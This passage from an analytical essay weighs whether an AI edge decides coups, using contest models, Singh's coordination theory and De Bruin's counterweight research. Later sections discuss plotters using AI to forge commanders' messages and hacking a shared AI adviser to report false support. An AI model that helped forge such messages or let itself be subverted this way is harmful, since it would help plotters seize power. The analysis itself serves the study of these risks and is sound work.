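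These estimates may be biased, since historians scored the armies knowing who had won. They may also understate the effect of technology if opponents in the same war tended to have similar weapons. And AI could improve intelligence and logistics, both of which did matter. Still, the estimates give little support to the idea that the side with better equipment generally wins.

An edge in AI can matter much less when a force's capacity also depends on other inputs. As a rough illustration, suppose capacity is AI ability to the power 0.2 multiplied by troop numbers to the power 0.8. These weights are invented, but a low weight for AI fits Steckler's account of how little military equipment AI can operate. A 10 per cent edge in AI then adds only about 2 per cent to capacity. At m = 10, with no defender's advantage, a guard with that edge has a 55 per cent chance against an equally large force,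 instead of 72 per cent.

If the army can bring four times as many troops to the palace as the guard, the guard would need AI 256 times as capable to make up for it. If AI and troops had equal weights, AI four times as capable would be enough. An edge in AI therefore becomes more useful as machines do more of the fighting. For now, a commander with too few troops would probably do better to recruit more.

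### If nobody resists

So far the calculations have assumed a fight, but most coups cause no deaths. Let r be the chance that a force with usable AI resists. If nobody resists, the plotters succeed as long as their AI can do the job. That requires a minimum level of capability, below which the attempt fails whatever the army does. Jia and colleagues describe a contest with a similar floor, in which a side that spends too little can't win even if its opponent spends less. Above the minimum:

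chance of success = (1 − r) + r × p

With m at 10 and no defender's advantage, the guard's 10 per cent edge has the following effect. These values are invented too.

| Chance that anyone resists (r) | Success with equal AI | Success with a 10% edge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 94% | 4 points |
| 0.9 | 55% | 75% | 20 points |

The edge adds about five times as much to the chance of success when resistance is likely. But the guard commander could gain even more by keeping the army in its barracks. Reducing r from 0.9 to 0.2 raises the chance of success with equal AI by 35 points, from 55 to 90 per cent, without any improvement in the guard's software.

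Plotters can succeed even when they would almost certainly lose a fight. If d is 2, a guard with a 10 per cent edge has practically no chance against an army that resists. But if the chance of resistance is only 0.2, the coup still succeeds about 80 per cent of the time. This is a serious problem for any claim that plotters must have better AI than their rivals, because they need it only against rivals who resist.

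The calculation is too simple because it treats r and p as separate. A general who knows that the guard has much better drones may decide not to fight, so an edge can help the plotters even if they never use it. Rivals may also give up for reasons unrelated to capability. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, both sides' efforts are equally effective, but victory is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. In the difference form, the keener side commits about 66 units of effort, the other side's best reply is to commit none, and the keener side wins 93 per cent of the time. A guard commander who expects prison if the coup fails may care about the outcome far more than an army general who could keep the same job under either president.

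### When an edge matters

A small edge in AI can decide a coup only if the rivals have AI they can use within hours to find the guard's drones or protect their own networks. A chatbot that helps headquarters write reports isn't enough. The effect of an edge therefore depends on which systems armies, police forces and security services have deployed, and how far those systems lag behind the best models inside AI companies.

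Each rival must also control its own AI. Suppose the army and the guard rent the same model from the same company. Their AI is equally capable, but the army would lose its access if the company's chief executive joined the plot and cut it off. A president who can give orders to both forces' machines poses a similar problem. Forethought warns that a sole supplier would be a single point of failure, because a secret loyalty or a software flaw would affect every system the military had bought from it. To judge whether rivals could check one another, one must know who runs their systems, who updates them and who can switch them off.

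The view also requires that small leads matter in the kind of contest that takes place. The battle estimates suggest that they often don't, at least for troops. They could matter more in hacking and drone combat, where a defender's head start in fixing flaws may be as important as the quality of the attacker's AI. It is also hard to know how large an edge to put into the formula, because developers' leads are usually measured in months, and how much capability a three-month lead adds depends on how fast AI is improving.

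Finally, somebody has to be willing to resist. The best evidence on this comes from what presidential guards, militias and police forces did in past coups, because they often had the means to fight and still had to decide whether to do so. Officers make that decision without knowing the odds, relying on rumours about the other side's drones and a guess about what other officers will do. A lead in AI may matter mostly by changing that guess.

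## The view that expectations and position decide coups

On the third view, a general's guess about what other officers will do matters more to a coup's outcome than either side's drones. *Seizing Power* (2014), by Naunihal Singh, gives the fullest account of this view. Singh, a political scientist who has taught at American military colleges, drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and on data covering 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000.

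Singh rejects two older views of coups, one that treats a coup as a battle won by the stronger or more skilful side, and another that treats it as a rough sort of election won by the more popular side. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book, explains why. Both sides in a coup want to rule the country and avoid a civil war that would ruin it, so they hold back force and usually surrender or flee once they seem to be losing. Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their politics had little to do with whom they backed. They wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers, so they picked the side more likely to win.

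### Two colonels and a radio station

In a coordination game, each player does best by doing what the others do. Singh uses a version in which the players want to act together but disagree about what to do.

Suppose the guard's commander has moved against the president, and two army colonels must choose sides before dawn. The tank colonel would rather the plotters won, and the paratroop colonel prefers the president. Both want to end up on the same side, because otherwise their soldiers would have to shoot at each other. The values in the table are made up. The first number in each cell is what the outcome is worth to the tank colonel, and the second is what it is worth to the paratroop colonel.

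| | Paratroops back the plotters | Paratroops back the president |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks back the plotters | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Tanks back the president | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither colonel would want to change alone. In one equilibrium both colonels back the plotters, and in the other both back the president. The colonels' preferences don't determine which one they reach.

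The officers' expectations decide the outcome in this table, which doesn't include anyone's weapons. Let q be the paratroop colonel's estimate of the chance that the tanks will back the plotters. Joining the plotters is then worth 2 × q on average, and staying loyal is worth 3 × (1 − q), so joining is better once q is above 0.6. A colonel who prefers the president will therefore desert if it seems likely enough that the tanks have joined the plotters, even if they haven't.

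This explains why plotters head for the radio station. They need to convince officers that the coup has already won, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Sutton's (2016) review, *Seizing Power*. On this argument, they should use the broadcast to announce that every important commander has joined, rather than to air their grievances. The announcement becomes true if enough commanders believe it.

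A broadcast also creates common knowledge, which private messages don't. Each officer hears the broadcast, knows that the others have heard it, and knows that they know this too. In GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó's "Coup" Failed*, Singh discussed the Venezuelan opposition leader's 2019 call for an uprising, which Guaidó made on Twitter at five in the morning. Few commanders would have been reading it, and none would have wanted state intelligence to see that they followed Guaidó. Singh said even a viral tweet reached about 2 per cent of the population over five days.

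The choice of speaker also matters. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook*, Singh explained that a general who appears in person is believable because people assume nobody would take such a risk without expecting to win. Defenders can use the same method, as King Juan Carlos did during Spain's attempted coup of 1981, when he opposed the plotters on television in military uniform. Singh credits that broadcast with defeating them.

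### Ghana, Moscow and some awkward cases

Singh's main statistical support is that coups succeed more often when senior officers lead them and when earlier coups in the same country succeeded. Singh thinks both make a new attempt look more likely to win. Sutton replies that senior officers may simply command more troops and weapons. Singh's explanation for the effect of earlier coups is also open to doubt. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that officers could easily blame earlier failures on incompetent plotters and still follow a new leader they respected.

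The seven Ghanaian cases, from 1967 to 1981, cover coups by top, middle and junior ranks. In 1967 the plotters controlled the messages officers received, creating what Singh calls a "fog of coup" that discouraged senior officers from opposing them, but loyal mid-level officers then arrested them. Singh counts the case in favour of the theory because the plot came close to succeeding, while The Strategy Bridge argues that the officers' loyalty outweighed the plotters' messaging. Some plotters do overcome the handicap of low rank, as Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings and other young officers did in June 1979 when they overthrew a military government headed by a general.

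The Soviet coup of August 1991 is the more important test because the plotters had support at the top of the armed forces. *Leading Plotters in the Armed Forces* (Foye 1991) reported within two weeks of the coup's failure that two top military leaders were under arrest and others had lost their posts. The plotters also had much more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, who led the resistance from the parliament building in Moscow. According to Singh, Yeltsin's side won by spreading misinformation that portrayed the plotters as decrepit old men whose soldiers were deserting in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment.

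This is a serious problem for the second view, since the plotters had an advantage in force and lost without a battle. One participant's memory fits Singh's account well. Viktor Baranets, then a spokesman for the Soviet Defence Ministry, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *The Soviet August Coup still resonates 20 years later* that the army hated Yeltsin and held back "only because we feared civil war".

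Other accounts give more weight to disobedience. *The August Coup*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, says that soldiers and elite KGB units refused to fire on the demonstrators or disperse them. The National Security Archive's introduction to documents from those days also says that key army units disobeyed orders and sided with the democrats. The two explanations are compatible, because a soldier who expects others to refuse will find it easier to refuse too. Either way, if the plotters had commanded machines that obeyed only them, they would not have doubted that their orders would be followed.

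Turkey's failed coup of 2016 fits this view less well. The plotters took over the state broadcaster and later CNN Türk, and still lost. Singh told On the Media that they made the mistakes of having a newscaster read an anonymous statement and leaving CNN Türk on air long enough for President Erdoğan to speak on it. Orbach gives more credit to the crowds who surrounded the tanks and to the opposition parties, all of which denounced the coup. Singh's explanation is plausible, but his theory is hard to test because it can attribute any failure to a badly delivered message.

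Orbach also thinks Singh dismisses ideology too quickly, and that taking seven of the eight case studies from Ghana makes this easier to do. In July 1944, the German officers who tried to kill Hitler assured others that the whole army had joined them. This claim influenced many officers while Hitler's fate was uncertain. But the conspirators failed to take the radio stations, and when Joseph Goebbels announced that Hitler was alive, even their supporters began to desert. Both sides had assumed that ordinary soldiers would never follow a revolt against a living Hitler.

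In Tokyo in February 1936, more than a thousand soldiers under junior officers occupied parts of the city, and the army's leaders were divided over what to do. Emperor Hirohito then ordered them to put down the revolt and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard himself. After that, nobody important could support the revolt. Ideology clearly mattered in both countries, but it arguably worked the way Singh describes, because each officer knew that the others revered Hitler or the emperor and could predict what they would do.

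### Insiders and outsiders

If expectations decide coups, people who already hold high office should have a large advantage. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) tested this with 477 military coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 229 succeeded. It counted an attempt as a success if the plotters held power for ten days.

They sorted the attempts by the leaders' political position, not by rank alone. Elite officers, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and junta members, belong to the political elite. Combat officers are political outsiders for whom the army is a job, even if some of them are generals. Gamal Abdel Nasser, an Egyptian colonel, therefore appears in both groups. In 1952 he led a coup as an outsider, with a general among the plotters. In 1954, as a member of the ruling junta, he ousted that general.

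| Who led the coup | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76.4% |
| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 29% |

Albrecht and colleagues think this large gap reflects insiders' greater ability to coordinate, and they cite Singh's argument that junior officers lack the influence to make a coup look like an accomplished fact. Their elite group includes heads of republican guards, so it would probably include the guard commander in the opening case. Based on the historical average, that commander would have about a three in four chance of success, not counting any difference in software.

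But Sutton's objection applies here too. The head of a guard has authority and contacts, but also has armed troops beside the palace. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* found that coups in the Middle East and North Africa succeeded more often when central military leaderships supported them. That could equally be because of the leaders' influence or the units they command, since their position gives them both.

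### Why success rates can mislead

These figures have a deeper problem, because plotters choose when to act. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) argues that plotters move as soon as their chances justify the risk of hanging. If so, the share of coups that succeed measures how much risk plotters accept and is weak evidence of the strength of the governments they attack.

A simple formula shows why. Suppose success would gain the plotters G and failure would cost them L. With a chance p of succeeding, they should act when p × G is at least (1 − p) × L, which means when

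p ≥ L / (G + L)

If plotters stand to gain as much from success as they would lose from failure, they wait for even odds. If they would lose three times as much as they would gain, they wait for a 75 per cent chance of success. When most plotters act as soon as their odds reach the threshold, the success rate settles near it, however strong or weak governments are. Capozza thinks this is why about half of all coups succeed, and why that share has barely changed while the number of attempts has fallen sharply.

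This selection problem affects any attempt to learn from coup outcomes, including those of future coups in which plotters use AI. Suppose a region has 100 groups of would-be plotters, and each waits until it has even odds of success. Without AI, ten groups reach even odds and attempt a coup, and about five succeed. With good AI, 30 groups do so, and about 15 succeed. Successful coups have tripled, but the success rate is still 50 per cent, so someone who looked only at that rate would conclude that AI made no difference. The number of attempts would be a better warning, though it leaves out cases where leaders gave in to a threat before anyone attempted a coup.

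The gap between insiders and outsiders might also have more to do with risk than with ability. Elite officers have good positions to lose, so they may wait for better odds. If both groups acted at the lowest odds they would accept, a 76.4 per cent success rate would mean that insiders consider failure about 3.2 times as bad as success is good. For outsiders, at 29 per cent, the figure would be about 0.4. That seems low for people who risk execution, so some outsiders were probably overconfident, or expected a purge and thought they had little to lose by acting.

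Capozza's claim is probably too strong. If De Bruin is right that counterweights make coups fail more often without deterring attempts, then plotters don't fully adjust to the forces they face, so success rates do carry some information about governments.

Capozza's model is also a coordination model, but capability matters more in it than in Singh's account. Each member of the elite has a weight in the contest, which comes from arms, command and proximity to the centre of power. People with none of these add no weight, however many there are, so a mob does not amount to even a small coup. By the same logic, a thousand copies of an AI system that writes plans would add no weight unless they also operated weapons, gave orders that units obeyed, or controlled something close to the centre of power. A palace guard already has proximity, and AI could add to its arms.

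In this model, winners purge losers, so undecided officers hurry to join the side they expect to win instead of letting others take the risks. A reputation for savagery therefore helps plotters, until it becomes so strong that officers don't want to join a junta that might purge them next. Capozza adds that indiscriminate terror brings governments down while selective terror protects them. If AI surveillance let a ruler identify exactly who had wavered, it could make terror more selective and give officers a stronger reason to stay loyal. This extrapolates from the model, which isn't about AI.

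### Using AI to shape what officers believe

If Singh is right, better AI would help the guard's commander mainly by changing what other officers expect. The plotters could, for example, broadcast a forged video of the army's chief of staff endorsing the coup while the real one was asleep or under arrest. In Tokyo or Madrid, a convincing forgery of the emperor or the king might have helped the plotters more than several battalions.

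Once officers know how easy forgery is, they also have less reason to believe a real general or president. A general's appearance on television persuades people because appearing is dangerous, but a forged appearance carries no risk for the general. When Erdoğan spoke to Turkey through an aide's phone in 2016, viewers accepted that it was him, but today some officers might want proof.

President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in late 2018, and he looked so stiff in the video of his New Year address that opponents called it a deepfake. On 7 January 2019, junior officers seized the state radio station and cited the address as a reason to doubt that he could govern. Loyal forces ended the attempt within hours. The case suggests that plotters can use uncertainty about whether a leader is well, or even alive, without anyone forging anything. It wasn't a coup attempt caused by a deepfake, since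 nobody has shown that the video was fake and the officers' complaint was about Bongo's fitness.

In December 2025, a fake AI-generated news report of a coup in France drew millions of views on Facebook. President Emmanuel Macron said that a worried African head of state had written to ask what was happening. But the video didn't start a coup. French commanders could call one another, and an officer who sees a clip in his feed can't tell whether other officers have seen it too, which is also Singh's complaint about Twitter.

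Control of military communications would be more useful to plotters than a viral clip. In the example of the two colonels, the guard could tell the paratroop colonel that the tank colonel had joined, and tell the tank colonel that the paratroop colonel had. If each believed the message, both would join, making both lies true. The German conspirators of 1944 tried something similar by telephone and teleprinter. AI could send every commander a different message at the same moment, in the voice of someone they trusted, and answer their questions.

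The colonels would discover the trick if they spoke to each other, so the plotters would also have to block or fake those calls. Under Singh's theory, private lies might not be enough, because they don't create common knowledge. Still, an officer who hears the same story from five apparently separate colleagues might not need a broadcast to be convinced. The lie also has to last only until the officer has committed troops, since proof of forgery that arrives hours later may come too late.

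Whether plotters need better AI than their opponents to deceive officers with forged messages depends on how well the army can check them. If officers have no tools for detecting forgeries, ordinary AI is good enough. If army headquarters can authenticate calls and warn every unit within minutes, the plotters must defeat those defences or already control the network. A signals officer with the right passwords might manage that with worse AI than a skilled outsider would need.

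A single AI adviser used by all officers would come closest to replacing the radio station. Forethought's scenario, in which plotters hack such a system and have it report broad support for the coup, fits Singh's theory closely, because every officer would receive the same advice and know that the others were consulting the same source. Control of the system would then matter more than how capable it was.

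Even an honest adviser's forecast could decide whether a coup succeeds. Suppose the adviser tells both colonels that the coup has a 65 per cent chance of success, and each takes this as the chance that the other will join. The paratroop colonel's threshold is 60 per cent and the tank colonel's is 40 per cent, so both join and the coup succeeds. If the adviser says 35 per cent, both stay loyal and the coup fails. Either forecast would look correct afterwards. Such a system might be safer if it refused to give odds during a coup, although officers would probably draw conclusions from the refusal too.

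One statistical study suggests that honest and better information would not favour plotters overall. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) fits a coordination model to data on about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. In the model, people get imperfect signals of a government's strength and decide whether to join. When the researchers simulated more reliable information across 398 country-years with coup attempts, the number of successes stayed at about 173. The main change was that fewer people joined large attempts that went on to fail.

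That second result rests on very few cases, since only three attempts in the data were large failures. The model also assumes that information has no effect on whether an attempt begins, whereas Capozza's argument implies that plotters would use better information to choose their moment. The simulation is about people learning the truth, so it can't show what happens when one side controls what everyone else sees.

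### When nobody knows whose AI is better

Officers' expectations depend partly on what they know about each side's strength. Suppose everyone knows that the guard's drones could destroy any unit that resisted alone. If the tanks join the plotters, the paratroop colonel's payoff from staying loyal is then −5 instead of 0. His threshold for joining drops from 60 per cent to 30. Even if the drones never take off, they have halved the amount of persuasion the plotters need. A coup without fighting therefore isn't evidence that capability was irrelevant.

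The model that Baker and colleagues use clarifies the limits of Singh's view. They measure a government's strength by the share of potential participants who must join for a coup to succeed. Expectations decide the result only when that share is between zero and one. At zero or below, the coup succeeds whatever anyone expects, and above one it fails even if everybody joins.

AI could move a country out of that middle range. A guard with enough obedient machines would need no allies, and a government with loyal machines could become so strong that no rumour would bring it down. Singh's evidence comes from coups in which people did the fighting and almost every plotter needed other people's cooperation, so we can learn less from it about a commander who doesn't need that cooperation.

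For now, though, officers would find it hard to know whether a rival had reached that point. Another force's AI is harder to judge than its tanks, which they can count and watch on exercise. A software update may have improved the AI last week, or half the drones may not work. A successful demonstration could come from a reliable system or from one that succeeded once in twenty attempts.

This uncertainty makes bluffing easier. A weak guard could claim to have taken control of the army's drones, and headquarters might be unable to disprove it before morning. The uncertainty also makes mistakes more likely. Two forces that each believe they have the better AI may both refuse to back down, in which case the contest formula from the previous section applies after all. Singh told On the Media that strong plotters usually carry out quick and nearly bloodless coups. That may depend on others being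 able to see their strength.

Baker and colleagues' typical estimate of the noise in what participants observe is about 1.75 times the normal variation in governments' strength. Above about 2.5 times, their model may no longer predict a single outcome, and the same facts could lead to either success or failure. These rough estimates change with how the researchers sort attempts into large and small, so they don't show how close any country is to that threshold. But if hidden AI capability added enough noise, a false rumour or a single early defection could decide the outcome.

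A faction that really is ahead may lose its advantage by revealing it. A hidden way into the army's network is most useful if nobody suspects it, but then it can't frighten anyone into staying in barracks. If the guard's commander proves it exists by shutting down one army radio link, the army may find the flaw and repair it within hours. Drones are less risky to reveal, because rivals who have seen them fly still need time to build a defence. A commander who wants to win without fighting might therefore gain more from a visible lead in drones than from a larger, secret lead in hacking.

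## What research on rival security forces shows

Many rulers have set up rival security forces as counterweights to their armies, so researchers can check whether these forces change how coups end. The political scientist Erica De Bruin reported in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) that counterweights make coup attempts more likely to fail but don't make them rarer. Her 2020 book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, added that they make an attempt more likely to turn into a civil war.

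### Which forces count

In *6+1 Questions*, an interview about her book, De Bruin (2021) says she used more than 2,200 government documents, plotters' memoirs, news stories and other sources to trace the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. For each force, she recorded who supervised it, who staffed it, what equipment it had and where it was deployed. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021) presents the same material for other researchers as the State Security Forces dataset, which covers 1960 to 2010.

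In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin says an armed force counts as a counterweight only if it meets two conditions. It must report to the regime outside the military chain of command, for example through an interior ministry, and it must have access to the centres of power that plotters would try to seize. An army brigade beside the palace fails the first condition, and even a well-armed police force on a remote frontier would presumably fail the second.

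Neither condition requires the force to be as strong as the army. De Bruin's result is therefore about forces that could get to the right place under their own orders, most of which were probably weaker than the military they were meant to check.

Earlier research concentrated on regimes that survived, such as the three Quinlivan studied. De Bruin compared countries and years with and without counterweights, and included both successful and failed coups.

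### Harder to plan, or more likely to meet resistance

Counterweights might defeat coups by making them harder to organise. Senior officers in a unified army meet regularly, so a few of them can discuss a plot without attracting attention, but the heads of separate forces rarely meet. Plotters in the army may therefore have to act without knowing what the other forces will do, and publicly call on them to join. De Bruin points out that plotters who can agree on everything beforehand may not need to move any troops, since they can announce that they have taken over.

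The other explanation is that counterweights give their own officers a reason to fight a coup. Over time, the officers of a presidential guard or militia acquire interests in the force, such as its budget and its place near the ruler. A general who seizes power has good reason to disband it, because the ousted ruler could use it to start a rebellion. The general may promise to leave it alone, but its officers have no way to hold a new government to that promise, which De Bruin calls a commitment problem. They may decide that resisting the coup is safer than trusting the general.

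In the example of the two colonels, the paratroop colonel would join the plotters at a 60 per cent chance that the tanks had joined, assuming that being on the plotters' winning side was worth 2 to him. If the plotters will probably disband his force, it might be worth only 0.5. He should then join only if 0.5 × q is at least 3 × (1 − q), so he has to be about 86 per cent sure that the tank colonel has joined. A broadcast that would win over most officers might not persuade him.

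De Bruin examined twelve failed and four successful coup attempts to see which explanation fitted better. The Strategy Bridge reports that commitment problems, including the threat of resistance, were much more prominent in these cases than coordination problems.

Sixteen cases are enough to compare explanations but too few to measure an effect, and the three-to-one ratio of failures to successes partly reflects which attempts De Bruin chose to study. The cases also include only coups that were attempted, which makes coordination problems hard to see. They leave out any plot that collapsed because the army's general never found a safe way to approach the guard's commander.

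Some evidence still favours the coordination explanation. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that in the Middle East and North Africa, counterbalancing works better against coups by elite officers than against coups by lower-ranking combat officers. One would expect this if counterbalancing works by disrupting contacts among senior officers. Both explanations could be right if coordination problems stop some plots early and resistance defeats many of the rest.

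### Kenya, 1982

De Bruin's book uses Kenya, Morocco under King Hassan II and Panama under Manuel Noriega to show how counterbalancing affects the outcome of a coup. In Kenya, Daniel arap Moi became president when Jomo Kenyatta died, and continued Kenyatta's authoritarian one-party rule. According to *Kenya*, a history by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, Nairobi was full of coup rumours by the summer of 1982. At least two plots were reportedly well advanced, with support beyond the air force and the university.

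The plot that went ahead started in the lower ranks of the air force. According to The Standard's *A not so secret coup and needless deaths*, Senior Sergeant Pancras Oteyo Akumu walked into the office of Senior Private Hezekiah Ochuka, saw "The Next President of Kenya" carved into the desk, and decided he had found his leader. Ochuka began recruiting at his own base, Embakasi. Intelligence officers had reports of a plot in the air force as early as May, but the airmen still launched their coup on 1 August.

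Worrall's *Kenya setting up new Air Force*, written at the time, reports that Major General Mahamoud Muhammad, the army's deputy commander, organised the attack that crushed the 1982 revolt in Nairobi and elsewhere in Kenya. Military Wiki's *1982 Kenyan coup d'état attempt* adds that the General Service Unit, a paramilitary wing of the police, took part and that the regular police joined later. The fighting killed 240 people.

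The government arrested about 2,000 of the air force's 2,500 officers and men. Moi then disbanded the service and gave Muhammad command of a new one. The government hanged Ochuka in 1987. The General Service Unit might have expected similar treatment if Ochuka had won, and De Bruin thinks this kind of fear makes counterweights fight.

In Kenya, the General Service Unit was a counterweight in De Bruin's sense, but the army, which counterweights are supposed to guard against, led the attack on the coup plotters. The case is good evidence that a coup fails when other armed forces resist it, but weaker evidence that those forces have to be outside the military.

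It also shows that advance warning can achieve little. The security services knew of a plot for about two months and didn't prevent it. AI might offer a government better detection, but that would not have helped in this case unless somebody had acted on it.

The rebels belonged to the air force, which had 2,500 people, about as many as the palace guard in the opening case. Soldiers and paramilitary police still defeated them. This case supports only limited conclusions, because a rebellion led by a senior private may not have been able to make much use of the aircraft. But that possibility is also a reason for caution about AI, since the most advanced equipment in the country is of little use to plotters who can't get its operators to cooperate.

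### What a new force costs the ruler

De Bruin found no drop in coup attempts when rulers had counterweights, though we would expect one if counterweights make coups fail. A coup attempt was more likely in the year after a ruler created a new counterweight.

Her explanation is that soldiers resent the new force. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, set out a model much like Capozza's threshold, but with a value for leaving things as they are, which helps to show how resentment could cancel out deterrence. If p is the plotters' chance of success, B is what success is worth, C is what failure is worth (a negative number) and S is what the present situation is worth, they act when

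p × B + (1 − p) × C > S

Suppose B is 100, C is −100 and S is 0. The officers then need better than even odds for a coup to be worth attempting. The president creates a militia, which cuts their chance of success from 50 to 35 per cent. That should deter them, but the militia also takes some of the army's money and standing, so S falls to −30. At 35 per cent, the expected value of a coup is also −30 (35 − 65). The officers are as tempted as they were before the militia existed, although their attempt is now more likely to fail. If they resented their losses slightly more, S would fall below −30 and they would be more tempted than before.

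These invented numbers show how De Bruin could be right about both coup success and coup attempts. The success rate can fall because a group that has become more desperate will accept worse odds. This answers Capozza's objection that the rate would stay constant because plotters adjust to the obstacles they face.

The benefit of a counterweight to the ruler could be small at first, and is greatest if the ruler survives the first years after creating it. For example, if a new militia raises the yearly risk of an attempt from 4 to 6 per cent but cuts the success rate from 50 to 30 per cent, the yearly risk of losing power falls only from 2 to 1.8 per cent. If the resentment later fades and the risk of an attempt returns to 4 per cent, the risk of losing power falls to 1.2 per cent.

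The type of rival force also seems to affect the risk of a coup. De Bruin compared four governments that created counterweights in the 1960s and early 1970s. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba set up paramilitary police and stayed in power. Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana built up a presidential guard, Modibo Keita in Mali developed a popular militia, and soldiers overthrew both. In the wider data, new militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year. New presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant relationship with that risk.

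Ghana therefore doesn't fit the general pattern very well, and a statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that guards are harmless. The difference between types is still plausible, because a militia can grow until the army looks dispensable, while a new intelligence service threatens officers personally by looking for disloyalty among them. If the same holds for AI, an agency that uses it to watch the officer corps may provoke more trouble than a police force that uses it to defend the ministries.

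The most serious danger is civil war. Coup attempts don't usually escalate that far, but De Bruin found that they are more likely to when the ruler has an armed counterweight. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic. The 1963 coup, which removed President Juan Bosch, was bloodless. The 1965 coup, whose leaders wanted to bring Bosch back, escalated into civil war.

The comparison holds the country constant but not its politics, since by 1965 Dominicans had a deposed president to fight for. The link with counterweights still makes sense, because willingness to resist defeats many coups but makes the others bloodier. If the guard surrenders, the coup ends quickly. If it fights and neither side wins quickly, the country has two armed governments.

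### Doubts about cause

A ruler's decision to create a counterweight can depend on the threat of a coup. A president who hears rumours of a plot may create a new guard, and the plotters may then attempt the coup they had already planned. The guard would appear shortly before the coup attempt without having caused it. De Bruin acknowledges that her data can't rule this out.

Kyzym (2024), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, examines how dictators manage to counterbalance, or split up their security forces, when the army might retaliate. Timing is part of the answer, since dictators counterbalance more after a coup against them has failed. Kyzym found a statistically significant but moderate effect using a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group of cases after an event with the change over the same period in cases without it. The study uses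 Sierra Leone and Turkey as examples, and the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published it online in November 2025.

A failed coup probably makes counterbalancing easier, because the ruler can arrest hostile officers and the rest have little power to object. But Gassebner and colleagues found that earlier coups are also among the most reliable predictors of new attempts. So a failed coup could lead both to a new militia and to another attempt within the year, even if no soldier objected to the militia.

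The same pattern could make counterweights look more effective than they are in the other half of De Bruin's findings. If rulers create counterweights after surviving a coup, then many rulers with counterweights had already shown that they could survive one, perhaps because their generals were loyal. Later coups against them might have failed even without the counterweights.

The bias could also make counterweights look better at preventing coup attempts than they are. Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing: latent concept and measurement*, notes that researchers disagree about when rulers take these precautions. Some find that rulers do so as the danger of a coup grows, and others that they wait until it has receded and the army is less able to punish them. In the second case, counterweights would tend to appear in years when coups were less likely anyway. De Bruin's finding that they did not reduce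 attempts would then be stronger evidence against them as a deterrent.

### Doubts about measurement

Results also change with the way researchers measure counterbalancing. In *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012), which covers 1961 to 2000, Powell concluded that counterbalancing does deter coup attempts. But Jin reports that while countries with paramilitary forces had fewer attempts and fewer successes, the effective number of ground combat organisations made no significant difference to either.

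An effective number counts forces according to their size. The usual formula divides 1 by the sum of the squares of each force's share of the total:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + ...)

Two equal forces give an N of 2. An army with 90 per cent of the troops and a guard with 10 per cent give 1 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2, barely more than an army alone. Syria's nine regular divisions and two guard divisions in 1998 score 1.4. The formula leaves out who commands a force and where it is based, but those two guard divisions were useful because they were beside Damascus. If a small force in the right place can stop a coup, a measure based on size would probably miss its effect.

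Böhmelt and Pilster argued in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (2015) that dividing the military reduces the risk of coups until there are about two equally strong organisations, after which further division may raise the risk again. Data for 1975 to 1999 strongly supported this U-shaped pattern for whether coups were attempted, but not for whether they succeeded.

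Böhmelt and Pilster's result is almost the reverse of De Bruin's. She found that counterweights affect whether coups succeed but not how often people attempt them, while they found an effect on attempts and no clear one on success. The two studies cover different years and measure different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But they suggest different answers to whether a rival force needs to be as strong as the plotters. Böhmelt and Pilster found the fewest attempts where rival forces were nearly equal, whereas in De Bruin's data a force could make a coup fail without being nearly as strong as the plotters.

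Gassebner and colleagues tested which explanations of coups hold up under any reasonable choice of model. They used extreme bounds analysis, which tests each factor repeatedly alongside different combinations of the others to see whether the result changes. They ran more than three million regressions on 66 factors, using monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence stood out as predictors of coups, while most of the other factors did not hold up.

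The test is deliberately strict, and its designers warn that a factor that fails it may still matter. It also covers only whether a coup is attempted. In a later review of De Bruin's book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Gutmann, one of the three, was "unimpressed" by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, which agrees with De Bruin's finding on attempts. Gutmann also wanted to see whether her result on success would hold with other measures of counterbalancing. That is a fair request, because the claim that rival forces make coups fail matters most for AI and rests largely on one researcher's data.

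To avoid relying on a single measure, Jin treats coup-proofing as a hidden quantity and estimates it from several visible signs, much as an examiner estimates ability from answers to different questions. The signs include the number of security forces, purges, cuts in military spending and civilians in cabinet posts. Who holds the cabinet posts matters because ministers can command the forces meant to counterbalance the army. In Gabon in 2019, interior troops and the national gendarmerie, which normally answer to the interior minister, were crucial in stopping a coup by junior officers. An interior minister from the army might have sided with the plotters.

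### Does a rival have to be as strong?

De Bruin checked whether a country's military strength could explain her results. Military strength was only weakly correlated with coup success and with counterbalancing. Together with the sixteen cases, this suggests that a counterweight needs the will and some means to resist more than it needs to match its opponents.

The formula from the discussion of edges, (1 − r) + r × p, shows why that could be true. Suppose the guard is loyal but weak enough that plotters in the army would win 70 per cent of fights against it.

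| | Chance of resistance (r) | Plotters' chance in a fight (p) | Coup succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak guard, unlikely to resist | 0.2 | 70% | 94% |
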